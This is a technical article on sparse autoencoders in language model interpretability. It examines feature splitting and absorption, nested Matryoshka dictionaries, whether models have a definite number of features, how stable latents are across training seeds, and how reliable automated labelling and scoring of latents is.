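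The most direct figure for splitting across a whole dictionary comes from stitching: roughly 65% of latents resemble something in a smaller dictionary. For another measure, Dalili and Mahdavi grouped the latents of two published SAEs into clusters with similar directions and counted the dimensions needed to capture 80% of each cluster's variation. The typical cluster had 2.2 latents per dimension in GPT-2 and 1.7 in Mistral-7B.

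The strictest measure of absorption counts the cases in which a probe can read the letter from the model's activations, all of the letter's main latents are inactive, and some other latent carries a large part of the information. Dalili and Mahdavi report that this happened 17% of the time in the published Mistral-7B dictionary. Chanin and colleagues think their own version probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases in which several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent fires only weakly. They found more absorption in wider dictionaries. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, shows the same trend from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents for almost every design, and suggests splitting as the likely cause. Enlarging a dictionary therefore raises the feature count but also tends to make individual latents less reliable.

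### Nested dictionaries as a remedy

The design that held up best in those tests was the Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries inside one another. The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first $m_2$ latents, which include the first $m_1$, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors at every size:

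$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b} - \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{d}_i \Big\|^2$$

(A further term, left out here, revives dead latents.) One of the paper's examples shows the problem that nesting should prevent. In a small model trained on children's stories, a dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily. In an ordinary dictionary of 1,000 latents, a specialized Lily latent had appeared, and the female latent no longer fired on that name. In a nested dictionary, the early latents must describe Lily without help from a later Lily latent, so the error at the smallest size would rise if the female latent stopped firing on the name.

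On artificial data with a known hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE recovered parent and child features almost exactly, while a standard SAE showed absorption. On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had much less absorption and less composition than other designs, but slightly worse reconstruction. *SAEBench* reports that absorption got only slightly worse as Matryoshka dictionaries grew. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used larger-scale artificial data and found that Matryoshka latents matched the true features best of the five designs it compared, despite poor reconstruction.

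Dalili and Mahdavi's results are much less favourable. They trained dictionaries of 24,576 latents on GPT-2 Small and measured strict absorption for first letters and for ten families of concepts, such as weekdays, countries and colours. TopK, the design of Gao and colleagues, picks the most active latents on each token, while BatchTopK picks them across a whole batch of tokens.

| Test | L0 | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
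|---|---|---|---|---|
| First letters | 60 | 22.0% | 14.8% | 19.3% |
| First letters | 120 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 35.0% |
| First letters | 240 | 17.8% | 28.1% | 46.6% |
| Concept families | 60 | 27.1% | 30.0% | 18.0% |
| Concept families | 120 | 25.0% | 29.6% | 25.2% |
| Concept families | 240 | 20.6% | 27.2% | 22.3% |

On first letters, the Matryoshka SAE was the worst of the three at L0s of 120 and 240. On concept families, it was clearly the best at an L0 of 60 and about level with TopK at the higher settings. These results come from a paper promoting a rival design, which gives each unit several directions instead of one, and the paper used a different model from the earlier tests. But an L0 of 120 or 240 is close to the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend, at least for their two models, so a method that helps mainly at low L0 would be of limited use. *Attribution-Guided Distillation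 of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which builds on the nested design and cites its good benchmark results, states that the design does not fully resolve these problems. Matryoshka training seems to be an improvement in some settings, but the evidence doesn't yet show that it solves absorption.

Even when nesting works as intended and improves the latents, their number still depends on how large the researcher makes the full dictionary and how they set the nested sizes. A small dictionary might have one latent for punctuation, and an ordinary large one might have three, for commas, full stops and question marks. A successful Matryoshka dictionary would have four, the general latent and the three specific ones. Of the three dictionaries, it would describe punctuation best, because it shows that the specific marks belong to a common kind. But with more room, it could also have separate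 latents for commas in lists and commas in numbers.

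## Whether there is a true number of features

Comparing the 30 million features found with a possible billion makes sense only if the model has a definite number of features. This second premise combines three claims. The model must build its activations from a fixed set of directions, whether or not anyone looks for them. An SAE must be able to identify those directions, given enough data and good training. And the SAE whose latents a laboratory counted must have identified them. A model could have exactly a billion features that no SAE can identify, and a method that works in principle can still fail in a given training run.

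### What would have to exist

Researchers have found many properties that models represent as directions. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, accepts this but separates it from a much stronger hypothesis, that a model's whole computation runs on such directions and that people can understand what each one means. Only the stronger hypothesis implies that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely, and Smith doubts that hypothesis. Concepts do not come in obvious units. "Dog" may be one concept or a compound of many breeds, and it is unclear whether a model should have a feature for dogs, for greyhounds, or for both. A model may also contain knowledge that no feature represents. A chess program can move its knights legally through the combined effect of many circuits and heuristics, with no component that represents the rule, so even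 a complete count of features would miss this knowledge.

In a later review of the essay, Smith thought that "could be" had been too cautious. But it seemed easier to defend the idea that models compute with a basic set of directions that need not mean anything to people. Those who accept basic units define them in different ways. For example, *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) defines "atoms" using its own measure of how directions relate to each other, and proves that SAEs can identify these atoms under certain conditions. A total number of features would depend on the definition used.

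### Why a dictionary may not be identifiable

Different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and always occur together, in varying strengths. The activations fill the quarter of a plane between the two directions. A pair of directions set slightly further apart encloses the same quarter, so it can also reproduce every activation. No amount of such data would show which pair the model uses. Inputs on which only one of the features occurs would help, because the true pair needs one latent for them and the wider pair needs two. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, note that even with noiseless data, recovering the true dictionary requires strong assumptions about its structure.

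Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which two dictionaries of $m$ latents must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their entries. Both must reproduce the data perfectly with at most $k$ active latents per example. Within each dictionary, two different sets of activities must never give the same vector. The data must also include a special set of $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ examples. For a dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active at once, that number has more than 350 digits. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a real dictionary may be identifiable from far less data, but the theorem can't show that it is.

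The true features of a real language model are unknown, so researchers can't check an SAE against them and instead compare SAEs with one another. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same directions and activations, apart from order and sign. They consider this a minimum requirement, since two runs that describe different mechanisms can't both be right. Agreement between runs is some evidence that they are right, but not proof, because both can make the same mistake.

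Agreement about directions isn't enough either. Nelson and colleagues proved that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. They found something similar when they trained standard TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. After they matched the latents of two runs, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But on the same text, the latents active in both runs made up only 40% of those active in either, which means the runs shared about 23 of their 40 active latents per token.

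### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that determines an SAE's starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in another to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, first by encoder weights and then separately by decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

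Two SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on an MLP layer of Meta's open model Llama 3 8B, shared about 30% of their latents, and two with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. The overlap fell with larger dictionaries or higher L0 and rose with longer training. Latents that recurred in more runs had better labels on average, but some unshared latents had good labels too. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it fired. Its closest available partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10.

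Pooling such runs inflates a count. On Pythia-160M, adding only the unshared latents from a second SAE would raise the total by 58%, from 32,768 to about 51,800. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, and about 35% of the latents in each appeared in no other. Pooling all nine would therefore give about 103,000 latents found in only one run, plus at least 21,000 recurring ones, even if every recurring latent appeared in all nine. The total would be nearly four times the original count, though all the runs used the same layer of the same unchanged model. More runs would probably raise it further, because the share of latents unique to one run fell but seemed to level off above zero.

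Song and colleagues are more optimistic, and argue that good design choices can make SAEs consistent. Matched latents in their TopK SAEs for language models had an average similarity of about 0.80, but an average can be that high even when many latents have no real counterpart. If 60% of latents matched at 0.98 and the other 40% at 0.53, the average would be 0.80, but those 40% would fail the 0.7 test. Song and colleagues favour TopK, partly because it did much better on artificial data, whereas Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with a penalty on activity were more stable on real models.

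### Stable and unstable latents

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs to measure how reliably each latent comes back. All were TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64, trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Taking one SAE as the reference, they estimated the reappearance probability of latent $i$ as the share of the other 95 that contain a latent with a similar direction:

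$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{95} \sum_{s=1}^{95} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \cos\!\left(\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}, \mathbf{d}_j^{(s)}\right) \ge 0.7 \right\}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}_i^{(0)}$ is the latent's direction in the reference SAE and $\mathbf{d}_j^{(s)}$ runs over the directions in SAE $s$. The average was about 0.75. The researchers called a latent stable if its probability was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. About 8,550 latents (52.2%) were stable, about 1,600 (9.8%) were unstable, and the other 38% fell in between.

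A count of only the stable latents also depends on how the researcher trains the SAE. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised L0 from 32 to 80, the stable share fell from 61.9% to 49.9%. In a ReLU SAE with an activity penalty and an L0 of 62, 81.0% of latents were stable and almost none were unstable, but the SAE explained 83.3% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89.2% for the main TopK design. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but it levelled off at about 8%.

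Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found a far larger effect of L0. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70m from three seeds and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. The stable share was 64% at an L0 of 64, 56% at 128 and 3.4% at 256, so raising L0 alone cut the number of stable latents from about 5,260 to about 280. At an L0 of 256, most latents fired rarely or never, but even among the rest only about 16% were stable.

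### What the stable latents do

Gerasimov and colleagues also tested how much the two groups matter. They switched off either $N$ randomly chosen stable latents or $4N$ unstable ones, then measured how well the SAE still reconstructed the activations and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token with that reconstruction put back into the model. The factor of four was meant to compensate for the unstable latents firing less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average against 0.44% for the stable ones.

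Switching off the unstable latents barely affected the reconstruction and made the predictions only modestly worse. Switching off a quarter as many stable latents worsened both much more. The comparison seems fair because the smaller number of stable latents more than offsets their higher firing rate, though they also tend to fire more strongly. So the stable latents account for most of the signal, but a raw count weights all latents equally.

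Stable and unstable latents also differ in content. An automated labeller used the word "substring" in 38.9% of its labels for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones. A typical unstable latent fires on words that start with "Tro", while a typical stable one fires on negations such as "no longer". The stable latents seem to depend on what the model has learned, because their share collapsed in a GPT-2 with random weights.

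### Different directions in the same subspace

Unstable latents are reproducible as a group, so counting only the stable ones and discarding the rest as noise would lose real structure. Two people can draw axes on the same sheet of paper at different angles, and both pairs describe the same plane even though none of the axes match. Similarly, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of variation among the unstable latents in one run also captured the unstable latents of other runs well, even though few individual latents matched. The shared region is not especially small, with an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768 by their measure.

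The researchers built an artificial example to show how this could happen. Each 32-dimensional activation was the sum of 8 features drawn from a set of 100. Eighty of the features had directions spread through the whole space, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. A count of reproducible latents would therefore have come to about 80, although there were 100 features. The researchers partly recovered the missing 20 by analysing the SAE's errors, but they had to specify in advance how many there were.

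The example shows that the mechanism is possible, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every unstable latent in a real model. The example also raises a doubt about the stable latents, because if a region is crowded with latents, any direction in it might pass the 0.7 test without being the same latent. Lim and colleagues checked this by comparing when matched latents fire. At L0s of 64 and 128, a stable latent's median correlation was 0.90 with its best match and 0.03 or less with its second-best. So the stable latents do seem to be the same from run to run.

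### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the best-developed case for a definite stock. Their theory starts from a postulate, that a model represents every input $x$ as a sum of directions from one fixed set:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\, \mathbf{a}_i$$

The $M$ directions $\mathbf{a}_i$ are the atoms. Their strengths $z_i(x)$ are never negative, and at most $K$ of the strengths are above zero for any input. The atoms must also be distinct enough that the strengths can be worked out from the sum. If the postulate is true, $M$ is the true number of features.

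The uniqueness theorem compares the atoms with any other dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly. Any such dictionary needs at least $K$ directions per input, and if it has fewer than $M$ entries, it must use at least $2K$ directions on some inputs. A dictionary with the same $M$ and $K$ must consist of the same atoms, possibly in a different order. The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that use $K$ or more directions per input, since these could just contain extra entries.

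The key condition is richness, which requires every set of $K$ atoms to occur together on some inputs, in widely varying strengths. This variation counts against combined latents such as "blue square", because a single direction can represent one mixture of blue and square, but not every mixture in which one is strong and the other weak. Real text can't fully satisfy the condition, since no token is both a comma and a full stop. The theorem shows only that atoms would be unique if they existed. Peng and colleagues point out that its conclusion is so strong that some readers may take it as evidence against the postulate.

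To test the theory they needed a result about dictionaries that are too small, because nobody knows $M$. They call this result the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\, T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$ or $M$. A larger dictionary leaves a smaller tail, so it recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. The guarantee requires an L0 equal to $K$, a reconstruction error reasonably close to the lowest possible, and data in which any two atoms sometimes occur apart.

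Suppose an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank. The tail beyond rank $m$ is then proportional to about $1/m$, so with $C$ set to 1, the guarantee covers roughly the first $\sqrt{m}$ atoms. It covers 100 atoms for a dictionary of 10,000 latents and 200 for one of 40,000, so the guaranteed share of the dictionary falls from 1% to 0.5%. In the paper's simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

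A further theorem predicts that a large enough dictionary will have latents that fire on the same inputs as a parent concept, such as "dog", and a child concept, such as "labrador". This is compatible with Dorrell's result that an optimal dictionary can't contain both a concept and a special case of it, because Dorrell assumed a penalty on total activity. Peng and colleagues instead limit the number of active latents and impose no penalty below the limit, so turning off the parent's latent has no benefit there. Whether "dog" is included in the count may therefore depend on the kind of SAE, even if the model has an atom for it.

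### Testing the theory

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on two embedding models, one from Google's Gemini family and one from Nvidia's Nemotron family. An embedding model turns a whole text into a single vector, for uses such as search. The dictionaries doubled in size at each step, from 512 to 131,072 latents, and L0 rose in stages from 32 to 128.

If dictionaries recover atoms in order of frequency, many latents of a small dictionary should appear in every larger one. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the Gemini directions and 69.4% of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different data should also share the atoms that occur often in both datasets, and between 26% and 59% of directions matched across such pairs. For principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at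 most 15% and usually near zero.

The most surprising prediction is that a parent latent lost to splitting should return in larger dictionaries. One example is the general latent for words that start with "a". For each two-letter beginning, the table gives the share of words on which this latent fired in three sizes of Gemini dictionary.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
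| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had replaced the general "a" latent on most of those words, and each combined its own two-letter beginning with some of the general "a" direction. The largest dictionary had both the general latent and the specific ones. But when the researchers trained the smaller dictionaries with an L0 of 128, like the largest, the dip disappeared. They conclude that limiting active latents too tightly may be the main cause of splitting. If so, the "a" latent was missing because of how the researchers had set L0, and its absence is not evidence about what the model represents.

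### Counting the latents that persist

These results suggest that it is better to count only the latents that persist in every larger dictionary. The 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary has 2,974 of them. The next table gives this count for three dictionary sizes, along with the number of latents that had a match in a second run of the same size with a different seed. The last column gives the result of retraining the smaller dictionary at an L0 of 128 and comparing it with the same larger ones.

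| Dictionary size and L0 | Matched in a second run | Persistent | Persistent if retrained at L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512, L0 = 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) | 221 |
| 4,096, L0 = 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,405 |
| 32,768, L0 = 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) | 12,893 |

The count of 2,974 persistent latents is more meaningful than the size of a dictionary, because it includes only latents that turn up again in larger dictionaries. But it isn't the number of features in the Gemini model. The count for the dictionary with 32,768 latents is more than five times as high, partly because those latents had to match in only two larger dictionaries rather than five. The largest dictionary has no persistent count, because there was nothing larger to compare it with. The count also leaves out rare atoms that didn't fit in any of the smaller dictionaries, and any features that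 SAEs recover only as a subspace.

The 0.7 threshold is also generous, because it counts two directions as the same even if they are about 46 degrees apart. At that angle, only about half of a direction's squared length (0.7² = 0.49) lies along its match, and the rest can be something else. Chance would almost never produce such a match in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so the matches are real, but a persistent latent may still be a blend. When Peng and colleagues compared how latents fire instead of comparing their directions, the persistent share of the Gemini dictionary fell from 72.6% to 59.7%.

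### What would settle the question

The two sides report similar findings but interpret them differently. In the Gemini results, the share of latents that recur with a new seed falls from 91.8% to 54.5% as the dictionary grows, while the number that recur rises from 470 to 17,856. Paulo and Belrose saw a falling share in their own experiments and concluded that SAEs diverge with scale. Peng and colleagues emphasize the rising number and conclude that larger SAEs recover more atoms.

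The two sides disagree mainly about the latents that do not recur. On the atomic theory, many of them are blends that a larger dictionary with a suitable L0 would separate into stable atoms. If they instead fail to recur because the choice of directions within a shared subspace is arbitrary, larger dictionaries will still contain different directions in each run. The two sides would also count the ring of months from the previous section differently. Dalili and Mahdavi treat such a ring as one feature with several dimensions, while Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary one-dimensional features can produce such shapes when their activities are correlated.

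Evidence from language models is mixed. Gerasimov and colleagues enlarged their dictionaries from 16,384 to 65,536 latents at several places in the models. At layer 4 of GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell from 21.9% to 8.8%, as the atomic theory would suggest. At layer 7 of Pythia-160M, it rose from 6.2% to 46.8%, though an unsuitable L0 or too little training for the larger dictionary might explain the rise. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested their predictions on the residual stream of a language model.

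In a decisive experiment, researchers would train dictionaries of many sizes on one language model, using several seeds per size, choosing L0 separately for each size, and training until the results settle. They would then find the subspace that the unstable latents of the small dictionaries share, and check whether larger dictionaries agree on individual directions within it. If the atomic theory is right, agreement should increase with dictionary size. If the choice of directions is free, each run should find the same subspace but with different latents in it.

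The same runs would show whether the number of recurring latents levels off as dictionaries grow, as it eventually should if there are finitely many features. Even then, the plateau would be only a lower bound on the number of features. In the artificial example with 100 features, the count would have levelled off at about 80.

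## When a latent counts as interpretable: labels, scores and thresholds

A latent counts as interpretable only if its label meets a threshold score, even if the latent reappears in every training run. The third premise of the argument is that once a label passes, someone knows what the latent means. Nobody can examine millions of latents, so language models write and grade nearly all the labels, and the count depends on how researchers set up both tasks.

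### From text to label to score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method, called automated interpretation, using GPT-4 to describe single neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presented an open-source version for SAEs.

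They first run 10 million tokens of text through the model and the SAE and record where each latent fires. For each latent, they pick 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, mark the active tokens and their strengths, and prompt a language model (the labeller) for a short description of what the excerpts have in common. In one example, the excerpts include "circle back" and "forced to retreat", and the label describes words for movement or change, often a return or reversal. A second language model (the judge) then uses the label to predict where the latent fires in other excerpts. The label gets a higher score when these predictions are more accurate.

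Bills and colleagues scored labels by simulation. The judge predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Paulo and colleagues added two yes-or-no tests that take less compute. In detection, the judge decides whether the latent fires anywhere in an excerpt. In fuzzing, the judge sees an excerpt with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those are the ones that activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues recommend using both tests because a label that names the right words but not the right context can do well at fuzzing and badly at detection.

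One estimate puts the cost of scoring 100,000 latents with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge at about \$590 by detection and \$18,700 by token-by-token simulation. At those prices, scoring every latent in Anthropic's largest dictionary would cost about \$200,000 by detection and over \$6 million by simulation.

The scores tend to be higher for better labels, but a passing score may not show that a label is right. When people rated 81 labels against excerpts, their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores.

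### Balanced tests and rare latents

Most latents are inactive on almost all text, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would nearly always be right. Researchers avoid this by testing on similar numbers of activating and non-activating excerpts. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), for example, uses 50 activating and 50 random excerpts per latent. Guessing then gives a score of 50%, but the latent activates on a much larger share of the test excerpts than it would in ordinary text.

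Suppose a label correctly identifies 90% of the tokens on which a latent fires (the label's sensitivity, or recall) and 90% of the tokens on which the latent is silent (the label's specificity). On a balanced test of tokens, it scores 90%. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents with an L0 of 64, the average latent fires on 64 out of every 16,384 tokens, or about 0.4%. In 100,000 tokens of ordinary text, the label would do this:

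| | Latent fires | Latent is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label predicts firing | 360 | 9,960 | 10,320 |
| Label predicts silence | 40 | 89,640 | 89,680 |
| Total | 400 | 99,600 | 100,000 |

Only 360 of the 10,320 tokens that the label picks out are real activations, so the label's precision is about 3.5%. Precision is even lower for rarer latents. Anthropic's largest dictionary has about 12 million live latents and fewer than 300 active per token, so its average live latent fires on less than 0.0025% of tokens. If a label for such a latent had the same 90% score, fewer than one in 4,000 of its predicted activations would be real.

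The problem is milder when the judge considers whole excerpts. If the 0.4% of tokens on which a latent is active are spread evenly, about 12% of 32-token excerpts contain an activation, and the precision rises to 55%. But according to Paulo and colleagues, activating examples make up less than 0.01% of the relevant contexts for a latent, and at that rate the precision is below 0.1%.

To reach 90% precision on the tokens in the table, the label would need a specificity of about 99.96%. A test with 50 random negatives can't establish that, because a label with 99% specificity would get all 50 right about 60% of the time. Yet only about a quarter of the tokens that label picked out in ordinary text would be real activations.

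A label with low precision can still be a good start for someone exploring a model. In the table, a token that fits the label is nearly nine times as likely as an average token to activate the latent. But the label would be a poor basis for claiming to know when the latent fires.

### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

EleutherAI, the group behind the open-source pipeline, gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall because it covers every activation, but low precision because it also covers uses of "stop" that don't activate the latent. The narrower label "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but lower recall, because it misses the activations after "won't".

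Random negatives seldom expose a label that is too broad, because few random excerpts contain the text that the label wrongly includes. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give an example for the simulation score in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label says "2000 and 2001". The score used ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The mistake can lower the score only if one of the five random excerpts contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5%, so a label that is wrong about one of its two years would almost always get a perfect score.

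Huang and colleagues then checked how accurate high-scoring labels were. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had a simulation score of at least 0.8, the top 0.6% of all neurons. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that each label covered, put them into sentences, and recorded whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they collected text on which the neuron fired and checked whether the label covered it. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

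Within this group, the simulation score had a correlation of −0.1 with the combined measure of precision and recall. All 300 labels had high scores, so there was little variation to correlate, but above the pass mark, a higher score did not indicate a better label. SAE latents are usually easier to label than neurons, so their error rates may well be lower, but the weakness of random negatives applies equally to latents.

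Precision also seems more informative than recall. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) compared scoring rules on neurons whose correct labels were known, such as those in the final layer of a classifier. On a scale where 1 means correct labels always rank above incorrect ones, precision scored 0.80 and recall 0.67.

### Choices that move the count

Labels depend heavily on which excerpts the labeller reads. Paulo and colleagues found that a labeller shown only the strongest activations writes concise, specific labels that fit those examples but miss many weaker ones. If it reads excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, its labels cover more but are sometimes too vague to be useful. Testing a narrow label on only the strongest activations would not reveal the weaker ones it misses.

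Researchers can make the test stricter by choosing harder negative examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds up to 50 excerpts where the latent is inactive but another latent with a similar direction fires. A label such as "the word 'stop'" is much more likely to fail on these excerpts than on random text.

The count can also depend on which language models write and score the labels. Paulo and colleagues found that larger models wrote labels that scored better, and that smaller judges gave lower scores. In simulation scoring, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave higher scores on average than Llama 3.1 70B, so switching from Llama to Claude could raise the count.

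van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how repeatable the scores are. They scored the same latents several times and changed one thing at a time: the collection of text, the random draw of activating examples, the labeller, or the wording of the label. They reported reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents. A value of 1 means perfectly repeatable scores, a value near or below zero means no repeatability, and researchers conventionally regard anything under 0.5 as poor. Each cell gives the value for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B, another open model.

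| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Labeller | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

Some latents may score differently on different text because they specialize, for instance in computer code. But scores were barely repeatable even between random draws from the same text, where they should differ little. For simulation and detection, the ten best latents from two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Fuzzing, the score closest to human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' test, was unreliable even when only the label's wording changed.

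The average scores barely reflected this. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text. A count can therefore look stable even though different latents pass each time. If 60% of latents passed each test purely by luck, two teams would both report 60%, but only 36% of the latents would pass both tests, and about 22% would pass three. Real scores depend on more than luck, but at a reliability of 0.07 or 0.18, they are closer to pure luck than a published count suggests.

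Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's design did, for every score and both models. van der Ben and colleagues used only one judge and 100 to 267 latents per condition, and they don't claim the result holds for all judges, layers or designs. They recommend that papers report the text, sampling method, number of draws, labeller and at least one measure of stability.

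### Many latents with one label

An accurate label can fail to identify a latent, because it may describe many others equally well. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, reanalysed 722 latents from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The latents had only 235 different labels, and 82% shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", described 101 latents. The researchers' notes show that these latents are not interchangeable, since one fires in algebra, another in scientific writing and another in several languages.

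Detection grades each label separately, so all 101 latents could pass and add 101 to the count. But someone who read the labels would learn of only one concept and couldn't tell the latents apart. The figures probably overstate the problem for a single dictionary, since the 101 latents come from two models and 18 layers, and much of the collection concerns a few topics in grammar. The figures are more relevant to totals across many dictionaries, such as *Gemma Scope*'s 30 million.

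McCann proposes showing the judge pairs of texts, one that activates the latent and one that activates only a similar latent, and asking which fits the label better. The label "plural nouns" would score about 50% on such pairs if both latents fire on plural nouns. McCann did not run this test. A correction that takes less computation is to divide each latent's score by the number of latents that share its label. If all 722 labeled latents had a perfect score of 1, the corrected scores would add up to 235, the number of different labels.

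### Latents that miss their own concept

When a label has low precision, the latent may be at fault instead of the label. Suppose "watermelon" is the best possible description of the text that activates a latent, but the latent fires on only half of the mentions of watermelon. A more careful labeller couldn't fix that. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens. Their "feature sensitivity" is the probability that a latent fires on text similar to the text that activates it. (The label's sensitivity in the earlier calculation runs the other way, from the latent's activations to the label.)

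Their method needs no written label. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 excerpts that activate a latent, asked it for ten new texts of the same kind, and recorded the share that also activated the latent. To check that the new texts were fair tests, they showed people 62 that had failed to activate the latent, alongside excerpts that did activate it. People rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real excerpts, compared with 83% of genuine activating excerpts, and rated only one failed text unrelated.

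The researchers sampled 10,000 latents from a *Gemma Scope* dictionary with about a million latents. Of the 2,061 that met their conditions for testing, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Most of these also had high sensitivity, but 82, about 6%, fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. Across all 2,061 tested latents, the correlation between sensitivity and interpretability score was only 0.24.

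Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries widened, from 0.92–0.94 at about 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 at a million. The trend held after the researchers controlled for how often latents fire, and it also appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven designs, including the Matryoshka SAE. At a given width, sensitivity rose with L0. Absorption can lower sensitivity.

The drop is small compared with the 16-fold increase in width, so the wider dictionaries probably still contain more sensitive latents in total. But the test excludes most of their latents. To be tested, a latent had to fire at least 15 times in 2 million tokens and keep firing on at least 90% of its own excerpts after the researchers shortened them to about 20 tokens. These conditions excluded 51% of latents at the smaller width and 79% at the larger, and nobody knows how sensitive those latents are. About 32,000 testable latents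 remain in the smaller dictionaries and 220,000 in the larger ones, a sevenfold increase.

### Whether the label or the latent is at fault

Defenders of counting can correctly reply that a label sometimes fails because the labeller is poor, not because the latent is meaningless, and that the count is then too low. *FADE: Why Bad Descriptions Happen to Good Features* (2025) scores the description separately from the latent's response to the concept, and its experiments show that a single score can mislead.

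Some latents also have a simple meaning that their inputs don't reveal. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires wherever such words are likely to come next, and those contexts are hard to describe, so the label based on the text that activates it had a detection score of only 0.6.

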